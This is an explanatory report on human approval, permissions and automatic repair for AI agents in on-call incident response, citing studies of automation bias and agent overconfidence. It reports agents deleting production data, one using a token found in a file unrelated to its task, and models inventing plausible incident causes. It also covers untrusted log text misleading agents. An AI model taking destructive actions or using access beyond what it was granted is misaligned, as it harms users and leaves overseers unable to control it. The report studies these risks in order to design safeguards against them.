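A much larger experiment comes from nursing, where the task and training are very different from an on-call engineer's. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed 10 patients, rating how concerned they were about each one from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI output, a prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, AI notes on the relevant data, or both. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they could question a prediction.

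Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. Performance can fall that far if the score measures how well participants distinguish emergencies from other cases, because a misleading prediction can make them more worried about the wrong patients. By these figures, one very inaccurate prediction nearly cancels the benefit of two accurate ones. The notes helped little when participants also saw a prediction. They followed wrong predictions even when the accompanying notes did not support them.

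*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how often people accepted an AI model's suggestions on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. With one form of assistance, people adopted 77% of correct suggestions and 61% of incorrect ones.

Approval would be a very weak filter if engineers did no better than this. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 diagnoses from an agent that is right 70% of the time.

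| | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Approved | 539 | 183 | 75% |
| Rejected | 161 | 117 | 58% |

The approvers stop 117 wrong diagnoses but also reject 161 right ones. With such approvers, the five-minute check from the earlier calculation would save time only if a wrong action wasted more than about 84 minutes, instead of about 30. Engineers who know their service may do much better, particularly since the model had low confidence on these questions.

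Automation bias can also be much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public on identifying aircraft with AI advice. Participants followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not cover errors of omission. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a team can't use a figure from one setting to judge how good its own approvers are.

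### Loss of skill

Approving an agent's work could also make engineers worse at checking it later. Palcuie asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and the rollback works. He worries that junior engineers will no longer get to practise on easy incidents and will be unprepared for a major one that Claude can't solve. He is also concerned about senior engineers, partly because a small team that keeps getting woken by the same fault has a strong reason to remove its cause, but less reason if an agent handles the alerts.

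Bainbridge raised a similar concern about automated plants monitored by people who had spent years running them by hand. The plants depend on skills that the next generation of operators may never acquire. Likewise, Palcuie can reject Claude's explanation of the lost cache because he has worked through that outage many times. An engineer who had only ever approved Claude's diagnoses would lack that experience.

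The evidence from software is weaker than the argument. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) draws on interviews with software engineering students about a project. AI helped them create a codebase quickly, but when something broke later, they had trouble understanding the AI's answers. One student who was stuck and short of time turned first to a different AI model. Such interviews show how people come to depend on AI, but they don't measure how much skill people lose. Students are also still learning skills that working engineers already have.

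*Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office-type work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. If this holds for incidents, engineers may not notice that they are losing practice. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Budichenko claims that senior engineers' skills have already declined and that people approve AI suggestions without properly checking them. The slides give no evidence for either claim, so both are one practitioner's opinion.

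Bainbridge suggests keeping operators in practice by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, training them on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She observes that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

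An on-call team could do something similar by handling some routine alerts without the agent, or by diagnosing past incidents from recorded telemetry. Reed recommends game days, exercises in which a team practises responding to a failure. Handling real alerts by hand gives more realistic practice, but it will make some incidents last longer.

### Comparison with ordinary human review

Engineers also misdiagnose incidents without AI, and they sometimes approve colleagues' changes carelessly. Palcuie admits that people, too, see two lines rise together on a graph and immediately blame a release. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers working without AI missed about half the planted defects. The database query that caused Grafana's outage had passed a human review. It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent with an approval step merely because some mistakes get through.

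Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *SecDrift* (2026), two researchers independently examined 90 AI-written programs in which static analysis had found no flaws. They agreed on 75 and disagreed about whether the other 15 were secure or contained a flaw that the tools had missed. Most of the disagreements involved weak cryptography or cross-site scripting. Whether such code is approved may therefore depend on who is on duty.

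*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection altogether. It proposes requiring several agents, possibly using different models, to agree before a change is accepted. But it concedes that a person who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may approve without any sign of doubt.

An agent that makes as many mistakes as people do may still need different safeguards, because it can repeat one mistake across every incident and mislead everyone who reads its diagnosis. In Tufano and colleagues' study, reviewers who worked unaided commented on more varied parts of the code than those who started from ChatGPT's review. A second reviewer who works independently is therefore likely to find something new, while two engineers who both start from the agent's account may overlook the same thing.

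*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers eventually kept only 52% of the suggestions they had first accepted. Discarding a suggestion later helps when the code hasn't been released, but it can't undo an approved command that has already deleted a database.

The fairest test would compare engineers working on the same incidents with and without an agent, including incidents that the agent gets wrong. The nursing experiment did this with patients instead of incidents, and neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case.

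### Presenting a diagnosis so that people can check it

Approvers are less likely to adopt the agent's mistake if they form their own view before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. But developers may not want to work this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred to have the AI review first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

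During an outage, an engineer can't spend half an hour on an independent investigation. As a compromise, the agent could show its evidence before its conclusion. It could post the error rates, recent changes and affected servers, and the engineer could write down a likely cause in one line before opening the diagnosis. If the two causes differ, the engineer knows to check more closely. The nursing experiment offers some support for this order. Reed interprets its results as showing that people coped better with AI errors when they saw only the AI's notes on the data, without its prediction.

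An approver also needs a quick way to check the conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A diagnosis should therefore link to each query behind it, with the time range and filters filled in, so the engineer can rerun or change the query. Links alone may not be enough, though. Johnson and colleagues found that theirs led to better fixes but no measurable gain in telling real warnings from false ones.

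The agent should also report evidence against its diagnosis and name the alternatives it could not rule out. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that presents evidence, alternatives and uncertainty along with its answer, but warns that operators could still trust the system too much. The table uses invented findings to show how this might work for the lost cache at Anthropic.

| Part of the diagnosis | Hard to check | Easier to check |
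|---|---|---|
| Cause | Demand has risen | The servers are short of capacity, because of higher demand or a lost cache |
| Evidence | A graph of requests and errors rising together | Links to queries for the number of prompts from users and the share of text that the cache supplies |
| Evidence against | None given | The number of prompts from users has not changed, which counts against higher demand |
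| Next step | Approve more servers | Check the cache before adding servers |

The version on the right gives an engineer who has never seen this outage a reason to doubt the obvious explanation, but only if the agent counted the prompts from users. The nurses tended to overlook notes that did not support a prediction, so the evidence against a diagnosis should probably come before the diagnosis itself.

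Requests for approval should be few enough for people to read properly. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) used a language model to rank 119 vulnerability reports that an automatic tool could not confirm, 67 of which described exploitable flaws. To find 90% of the exploitable ones, an analyst would have to inspect 74 reports in the model's order, compared with an expected 107 in random order and 61 in a perfect ranking. The model's ranking saves about a third of the work, but an analyst who stopped there would miss six or seven exploitable flaws, so somebody still has to sample the rest.

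A team can test its approval step by including wrong diagnoses in a drill. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Using recorded incidents avoids this problem. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. An on-call team could give its engineers 30 past incidents with an agent's diagnosis attached, 10 of them wrong, and the usual few minutes to decide on each. If the engineers approve six of the 10 wrong diagnoses, the team learns that they missed more than half of the agent's mistakes in the drill, which it would not have learned from months of approvals in production.

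## Which checks should people keep?

An agent should need a person's approval for any action that the team can't undo, that could affect many users at once, or whose effect nobody can check quickly. It can take other actions alone if its permissions limit it to those actions. Careful approval takes time and still misses some mistakes, so a team should use it where a mistake would do the most harm.

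Together, the three properties roughly determine how much harm a wrong action does:

harm = share of users affected × (time to notice the mistake + time to undo it)

The result is the number of minutes for which the average user is affected. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wrong action | Users affected | Time to notice | Time to undo | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of 20 healthy copies of a service | 5% | 1 min | 1 min | 0.1 min |
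| Release a faulty fix to 1% of users | 1% | 5 min | 10 min | 0.15 min |
| Release the same fix to everyone | 100% | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| Expose some customers' records | 2% | 30 days | 1 min | 864 min |
| Delete the only copy of the data | 100% | 1 min | Never | No limit |

The formula is crude because it treats a minute of exposed records like a minute of outage, but it shows why security and operations work need different checks. Engineers usually notice a faulty release within minutes because errors rise. If an agent wrongly dismisses a security warning, anyone can reopen it with one click, but nothing prompts them to, so the vulnerability may stay in the code for years.

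### Ten common actions

The next table applies the three properties to a service with paying customers. A team could be more relaxed about an internal tool that few people use.

| Action | Who decides | Evidence required | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query logs | The agent | An alert or an engineer's question | Stop the query if it overloads the monitoring system |
| Comment on a pull request | The agent | The line of code and a path by which an attacker could reach it | Correct or delete the comment |
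| Dismiss a security warning | An engineer, after the agent has sorted the warnings | The code or production setting that makes the warning wrong | Reopen it, if the team keeps dismissed warnings and rereads a sample |
| Merge a security fix | An engineer who did not write it | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, plus tests of normal use | Revert the change, which brings the vulnerability back |
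| Roll back a release | The on-call engineer, or a rule agreed in advance | Errors that began with the release and affect the new version more than the old | Deploy the newer version again |
| Restart a program | The on-call engineer, or a rule agreed in advance | Saved logs, and enough healthy copies to carry the traffic | None for whatever the program held in memory |
| Add servers | The on-call engineer, or a rule with a spending cap | A rise in requests from users | Remove the servers |
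| Change access rights | The system's owner and a second engineer | The exact permission, the reason for it and an end date | Restore the old rights, although people may already have read the data |
| Delete data | The data's owner and a second engineer | A list of what the command will delete, and a backup the team has successfully restored | A delay before deletion, or a backup that the same credentials can't reach |
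| Report a vulnerability to another project | An engineer who has reproduced it | The reproduction, and a check against the project's own definition of a vulnerability | Withdraw the report, though the maintainers have lost the time |

Several of these answers depend on the system. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) contrasts restarting a stateless service, which stores no data of its own, with restarting a database that other programs depend on. The first may be safe to automate, but the second could damage data. A rollback is also harder to reverse than it looks if the new release changed the format of stored data, because the old version may be unable to read the new data. The team can check this before the release and record whether a rollback is safe.

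Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend a similar classification in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where errors would have serious consequences, for example before a system reset or the deletion of critical records.

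Speed of verification is a more practical third criterion than likelihood of error. A team can rarely estimate how often an agent will misjudge an unfamiliar kind of failure, but it can usually say how soon someone would notice the mistake.

The agencies are stricter than many companies. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent change an important production database even with approval. They illustrate the dangers with invented scenarios and don't measure how much each safeguard helps, so their recommendations rest on expert judgement. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but again told them to start with lower-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

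Practitioners disagree about whether the agent should help decide when it needs approval. LeadDev's article suggests a checkpoint whenever the system is unsure or the risk is high. The agencies advise leaving the decision to the system's designers or operators, not the agent. The agencies' rule is safer, because an agent can be wrong without showing doubt, as Claude is when it blames a lost cache on a shortage of servers. A team can still let an agent ask for help when it is unsure, as long as being confident never lets it skip a required approval.

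### Why limits belong in permissions

A model usually follows an instruction such as "never delete anything in production", but that isn't reliable enough to prevent a rare and disastrous action. Suppose an agent would delete something in 1,000 sessions a year without the instruction, and the instruction prevents this 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one deletion in the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent's credentials don't allow deletion, the storage system refuses every delete command the agent sends.

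A restriction inside the agent's own software can also leave a gap. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a file on developers' computers that may hold the login profiles for several AWS accounts. Even if a developer blocks the agent's file-reading tool from opening this file, the agent can still use any profile in it by running an AWS command, because AWS's own software reads the file directly. The guide recommends pointing AWS's software to a separate file that contains only the profiles the agent needs. These might allow it to view production but change only the development account.

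Read-only credentials remove most of the risk of a wrong mitigation, but they don't stop an agent from reading customers' data or overloading a monitoring system with queries. They also fail if the agent can read a stored password that gives it more access. At PocketOS, the agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. A team should keep passwords and tokens out of everything a read-only agent can open.

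When an agent does have to change something, its token should be limited to the exact resources, operations and period that the task requires, as the agencies recommend. An agent that makes changes for one hour in each of 20 incidents needs access for 20 hours a year, while a permanent token works for all 8,760. Even a short-lived token needs a narrow scope, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

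The agent must also be unable to extend its own access. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a simple way to ensure this with Kiro's command-line tool. The developer sets up one agent with read-only access and another with higher permissions, and types a command to switch between them. The read-only agent can't switch by writing the same command in its answer, because the tool treats the answer as ordinary text.

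Backups need separate credentials, ideally in a separate account, so that one mistaken command can't delete both the data and its copy. The team should also practise restoring the backups. The team can protect logs in the same way, since engineers need them to work out what an agent did. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

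An agent's own explanation, written afterwards, is a poor substitute for a record made at the time. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) lists what to record for every action:

- the data the agent saw
- the policies in force and the version of the model
- the hypotheses it considered and rejected
- what it did, and the outcome

The outcome should come from the system's own measurements. If an agent reports that it restarted one server, the server's log can confirm it.

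### A second person and a gradual release

A second person is most useful before a deletion, a change of access rights or a production change that could affect many users. That person needs to see the exact change, its expected effect and the agent's reason for it. Before a deletion, the reviewer should read the list of resources that the command will remove and confirm that each belongs to the right system. Neither Claude nor Alexey Grigorev checked such a list before the DataTalks.Club database was deleted.

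In an example AWS published for its own products, this step is part of how changes reach production. The agent edits the code or the written description of the servers and opens a pull request. After a developer reads and approves it, ordinary automated software, called the deployment pipeline, makes the change. The agent doesn't need permission to change production itself, and the developer approves the same text that the pipeline will use. This takes longer than running a command directly, so it suits a lasting repair better than an urgent restart.

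Review alone is a weak safeguard when many changes skip it. *The Rollback Is the Product*, a September 2026 blog post by paddo, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more production incidents they could trace to AI-generated code. As paddo notes, neither source follows individual changes from review to failure, so they don't prove that missing reviews caused the incidents. Both companies sell tools for measuring software work or monitoring software.

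Gradual release limits the damage from changes that reviewers approve wrongly or never read. A team might send 1% of its traffic to the new version for ten minutes, then 10%, 50% and finally all of it. At each stage, monitoring software compares the two versions and returns all traffic to the old one if the new one fails more often. Ordinary code can make this comparison, so the safeguard works even if an agent wrote the change and misjudged its effect.

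A small first stage can miss rare faults. If the service receives 100,000 requests in those ten minutes, the 1% stage handles 1,000. A bug that breaks one request in 50 will produce about 20 errors, which are easy to see, but a bug that breaks one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of producing any. Most vulnerabilities produce no errors during normal use, so a release without errors isn't evidence that a security fix works.

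Configuration, data and automation, rather than pull requests, triggered the worst outages of the past year, according to paddo. The network policy that broke iLert's status pages was this kind of change. Teams that release code gradually but apply new settings everywhere at once leave a common cause of outages unchecked.

### What three organisations allow

The Kiro team, Anthropic's continuous-integration team and AWS have each described some of their rules. The rules differ most on whether an agent may change a running system.

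| | Kiro team | Anthropic's continuous-integration team | AWS, after its December 2025 outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does alone | Investigates and posts a diagnosis on the ticket | Investigates and posts reports; a separate agent adjusts feature flags | AWS has not said |
| What people do | Decide whether to escalate or address a bug | Review, merge and deploy fixes | Review one another's access to production |
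| Main technical limit | Read-only access to AWS accounts | Changes need approval before they merge | AWS has not said |

The Kiro team's agent has read-only credentials for the accounts it investigates, so it can't restart, resize or delete anything in them. It does post to tickets, correct documentation and draft new playbooks, which engineers review. Somarouthu writes that the team can require approval for the few tool calls that do more than read, but doesn't say which calls require it.

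The team also checks ambiguous cases by putting the question to models from three providers. If the models disagree, the agent collects more evidence. This is safer than treating agreement as approval, since different models can make the same mistake. The agencies go further and suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person added only when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents would work badly if they all relied on the same misleading graph.

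At Anthropic, the agent that investigates incidents has its own service account. It usually delivers a fix as a pull request. When engineers need more servers or have to take part of a cluster out of use, the agent only gives advice. The team's rules are stricter for code than for feature flags. According to Anthropic, a separate agent sends a small share of traffic to a new feature, watches for problems, and turns the feature flag up or down automatically.

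Feature flags suit an agent well because it can change them in small steps and undo each change within seconds. Turning a flag up exposes more users to new code, while turning it down usually returns them to code that worked before. A cautious team could therefore let an agent turn flags down freely but limit how fast it turns them up.

The engineer who built the flag agent gave it his own permissions. This is convenient, but the agent may be able to do anything he can, and a log may not show which of them acted. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent. The starter kit Anthropic offers other teams is more restrictive than this part of its own setup, because it gives the agent read-only access.

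Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access at AWS, and Jacobs reports that it also added staff training. Peer review would help if the reviewer noticed that a role was too broad. But The Stack points out that AWS did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a peer approves an engineer's access in the morning and the agent uses it all day, nobody has reviewed what the agent does.

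Amazon's shopping site had its own outages in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it has introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note obtained by CNBC that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The note is consistent with Amazon's denial if the friction applies to all changes to those parts, whether or not they involve AI.

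Amazon's own account supports rules about actions instead of rules about AI-written code. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed that incident. Amazon also admits that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A limit on blast radius would have addressed that wherever the advice came from.

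Peer review also requires enough reviewers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Amazon's remedy depends on the kind of employees it has been laying off by the thousands. If a team makes 40 production changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes, almost one engineer's whole day. If agents double the number of changes, the team needs a second engineer or has to halve the time for each review. Requiring peer review only for changes that have wide effects or can't be reversed keeps the workload manageable.

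### Text that outsiders can write

Text written by outsiders, such as log lines or pull request descriptions, can mislead an agent that reads it, so a team should treat such text as untrusted and give the agent few permissions.

For a diagnosis agent, this means separating investigation from repair. An agent with read-only access reads the logs and reports a cause. Another program, which doesn't read the logs, carries out the repair. This program should accept only actions from a short list, such as "roll back the latest release of the checkout service", and check the error rates itself. The agencies likewise recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

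Classmethod's two agents share a conversation. When the developer switches from the read-only agent to the one with higher permissions, the second agent sees everything the first has read. The developer doesn't have to explain the problem again, but any text that misled the investigation is still there when the agent can act. Starting a new session from a short conclusion that the engineer has read and checked would be safer.

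A security review agent also works mainly with text that other people wrote. If it reviews contributions from the public, it needs access to the code and permission to post a comment. It doesn't need production credentials, and it shouldn't be able to merge the change it is reviewing.

### Approvals that a team can give in advance

Requiring approval can prolong an outage, because users wait while an engineer wakes up, finds a computer and reads the diagnosis. For routine mitigations, the team can avoid this delay by approving the action in advance, during working hours. The team decides which action to allow, under what conditions and how often, and gives the agent only that permission.

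LeadDev's article recommends that an agent choose from a list of safe functions with fixed parameters instead of writing its own commands. The conditions for pre-approved actions should also depend on measurements that ordinary code can check, not on the agent's diagnosis. Otherwise, a wrong diagnosis could trigger one of these actions. This table gives examples for a service that runs in 20 copies.

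| Approved action | Conditions | Limit | When the agent must call someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of a stateless service | That copy fails its health check and the others pass | Three copies an hour | The same copy fails again |
| Roll back the latest release | The release is under an hour old, the team has marked it as safe to undo, and it fails more often than the old version | Once per incident | Errors continue for five minutes |
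| Add servers | Users are sending more requests than usual | 30% more servers | The service reaches the limit |
| Turn a feature flag down | Only requests that use the feature are failing | One flag | Errors continue for five minutes |
| Delete temporary files | The disk is nearly full | One folder, containing only files that the program can recreate | The disk is still nearly full |

These conditions would have prevented the wrong rollback in the earlier iLert example, because the network policy would have affected the old version as much as the new one and the comparison would have shown no difference. They would also have stopped an agent from adding servers to make up for a lost cache, as long as the team counted user requests rather than total server load.

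Limits have to cover repeated actions as well as single ones. An agent allowed to restart one copy at a time could restart all 20 within a few minutes without breaking that rule. A limit of three restarts an hour would hold it to 15% of the copies in the first hour, which gives someone time to look. The limit must also apply to all agents combined. The Kiro team had a similar problem with tickets, and its agents now share a record so that when ten of them investigate the same incident, they file one ticket with another team instead of ten.

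Somarouthu describes the operating rules in the Kiro agent's instruction file as human judgements that the team makes once and the agent applies from then on. This is a good description of advance approval, but writing a rule in an instruction file doesn't enforce it. If the rule allows three restarts an hour, the software that performs the restarts should count them and enforce the limit.

With such a list, only incidents that don't qualify for a listed action have to wait for approval. If an approval takes eight minutes at night and 70 out of 100 incidents qualify, the average wait falls from 8 minutes to 2.4. While the other 30 wait, the agent can prepare the exact command, the evidence for and against it, and the steps to undo it, so that the engineer can start checking immediately.

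The drawback of advance approval is that nobody reviews the particular case before the agent acts, and a condition that made sense in March may be wrong by June if the service has changed. Each approval should therefore have a named owner and an end date. Engineers also need a simple way to switch the automation off, as LeadDev's article recommends, and the agent should not be able to switch it back on.

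People can approve some actions only during the incident. LeadDev's article gives the example of moving a production service from its main database to a standby copy, which the system can suggest but a person should approve. If the standby is a few seconds behind, the latest orders may disappear. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how long the main database is likely to be down and what the missing orders are worth, which nobody knows in advance.

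Deleting customers' data is almost never urgent. An engineer who needs a damaged table out of the way can usually rename or disconnect it and leave the deletion for a working day, when the second person is awake.

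## When could an agent repair faults before a person is called?

An agent could reasonably repair a fault before a person is called if the fault is familiar, the repair is easy to undo, and ordinary monitoring software calls an engineer when the repair fails. The case is much weaker for unfamiliar faults, mainly because the agents tested so far are poor at recognising when they are wrong.

Software already repairs some faults without calling a person. Kubernetes, for example, restarts crashed programs. According to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), such automation handles only the conditions its developers anticipated. An agent adapts its repair to the evidence, so it might restart a service in one case and scale it up in another, even when the symptom is the same, as Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains.

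### Tane's case for agents as first responders

The engineer Boris Tane wants agents to respond first. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that on-call work is organised around a shortage that no longer exists, because until recently only a person could look at telemetry and decide whether something was wrong. Waking people is disruptive, so teams set alert thresholds high, compress millions of measurements into a few graphs, and share the night shifts. In his view, better thresholds can't cure alert fatigue, because the whole system exists to ration human attention.

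He describes an engineer who is called away from dinner, opens four dashboards, compares them with recent releases, and concludes that nothing serious is wrong. If an agent can read the data and reach that conclusion cheaply, a team no longer has to ignore weak signals, such as a response time that has crept up by 3%, and can run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. The agent dismisses false alarms and records its reasons, investigates the rest, repairs what it can, and calls an engineer only for new problems, with the evidence already collected.

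Tane also thinks teams have little choice, because coding agents change production so often that the time people need to find out what broke now limits how fast a team can work. His agents would also check each pull request before release, for instance for changes that would lock a database table customers are using.

Tane has a financial interest in this argument because he is building a company, polylane, on its premise, but much of it holds up. Investigating more signals requires only read access, and Meta's agent already runs several thousand investigations a month that start from alerts. But Ghosh and colleagues leave every mitigation to people, so Meta's practice supports only the investigative half of Tane's proposal.

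Having an agent watch a system also uses computing resources. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that monitors Elasticsearch, a search database, and repairs it without human approval. Each run uses about 360,000 tokens, and the agent is set to run every five minutes, so it would use about 104 million tokens a day on one system.

More checks also create more opportunities for unnecessary repairs. Suppose an agent examines 2,000 weak signals a day, nearly all of them harmless, and wrongly decides to repair something in 1% of cases. It would make about 20 needless changes to production every day, more than an engineer who receives few alerts could make.

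### Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied to Tane the next day. He treats operations work as a control problem, in which someone observes a system and acts to keep it healthy. According to Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems, a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of conditions. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a house in a heatwave. An agent is complex enough, in principle, to deal with many kinds of fault, but that complexity makes its actions harder for people to predict.

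Hochstein points to the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where complex automation behaved unexpectedly. He also cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a sign that agents can pursue a goal in ways no reasonable colleague would. He expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

He accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which an agent tries to repair the fault without asking for help and makes it worse. Suppose an agent mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers. It adds servers and, when the errors continue, restarts the old ones. The restarts raise the load, which the agent takes as further evidence of a shortage. By the time an engineer joins, they have to separate the effects of the original fault from those of the agent's changes, and the agent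 may still be making more.

Hochstein predicts such an incident but doesn't claim that one has happened. One wouldn't necessarily defeat Tane's case. If an agent shortened 300 incidents by ten minutes each, it would save 50 hours of disruption, so users would still be better off overall after one additional 13-hour outage. That balance would change if such outages were frequent, or if the agent destroyed something that nobody could restore.

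### Levels of automation

Palcuie takes a position between the two. He adapts a scale that car engineers published in 2014 to describe self-driving cars. For incidents, he asks who detects the fault, who responds first, who prevents a repeat, and in which systems the automation works.

| Level | In a car | In incident response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some assistance | Some help with detecting faults |
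| 2 | Automatic braking, lane following and cruise control | Alerts fire reliably; people carry out mitigations and write every fix |
| 3 | The car drives in some conditions, and a driver takes over when needed | People and AI share the response |
| 4 | A taxi without a driver, in places it can handle | AI responds without people, in services it can handle |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere | An agent can join any team and learn its systems |

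Palcuie places current practice at level 3. He doesn't yet trust Claude to fix incidents alone, but he doesn't rule out level 4 later. He would welcome level 4 for standard mitigations such as obvious rollbacks, because engineers could spend their time preventing whole classes of fault.

At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when something unexpected happens, whereas at level 4 the system must either handle the problem or recognise that it can't and stop safely. The scale also implies that a team can't buy an agent that operates at level 4 everywhere, since an agent may manage one carefully monitored service and fail on another.

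PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, claims that its agent can perform deep diagnosis "before a human is ever awakened", according to APMdigest's *PagerDuty Announces Spring 2026 Release*. The on-call version, which entered early access on 31 July according to PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026), lags behind that claim. It starts at the same moment as the human responder and neither replaces nor delays the call, according to PagerDuty's instructions in *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*. Engineers therefore hear about an outage without waiting for the agent to fail first, but they are still woken.

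### Can an agent tell when a fault is beyond it?

The disagreement between Tane and Hochstein depends mainly on whether an agent can recognise a fault it can't handle. In Tane's design, the agent decides whether it can fix the problem and calls an engineer if it can't. Hochstein's scenario begins when the agent wrongly decides it can fix the problem.

One requirement is that the agent be calibrated, meaning that it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can be perfectly calibrated while reporting the same confidence every time. If it is right in 70% of incidents and always reports 70%, its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which incidents need a person. To escalate well, the agent must also report lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right.

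The most detailed test of this used coding tasks, not incidents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

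| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Success rated above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The models were far too confident, and their confidence barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but it fell about as much when the patch succeeded as when it failed. If an agent called an engineer whenever its confidence dropped, the calls would therefore have little to do with whether the patch was going to work.

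Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of failed patches that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. An agent allowed to act alone above that threshold would still have applied almost half of the failed patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it didn't help to tell them apart. Newer models may do better, and diagnosing an incident involves different evidence from reviewing a patch.

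Tests of diagnosis agents point to a similar weakness. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examines the failures of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model. With its most accurate set of structured tools, the model chose the wrong root cause in 16.4% of cases. It had considered the true cause in 84 to 95% of its wrong investigations, depending on the configuration. It also tended to look for confirmation. When it used a tool to gather evidence for a wrong candidate, it kept that candidate 83% of the time.

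These results weaken the rule that an agent should call a person only for a new kind of fault. In most of its failures, Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the right cause and then dropped it, so unfamiliarity with the fault wasn't the problem. Models also don't reliably become more cautious when evidence is missing. Tran and colleagues found that models given sparse incident reports often invented plausible causes. In one case, a model attributed the incident to a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database" when the cause was a changed setting in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers.

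### When the agent cannot see the cause

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only diagnosis agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and evaluated with ten injected faults and interviews with six engineers at one company. An early version included a confidence score generated by the model, which the researchers removed because it was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same case. They replaced it with a label that ordinary code calculates from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks, that matched the alert.

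The new label is consistent, but it measures how much evidence the agent collected, not whether its diagnosis is right. For the report that reviewers scored lowest, all 20 queries succeeded and all three types of source matched, which counts as "Very High" under the researchers' rule. But the reviewers found the cause only partly correct and the recommended steps too vague to carry out. Several of the engineers suggested letting the label fall when evidence is missing, but never rise above what the evidence supports.

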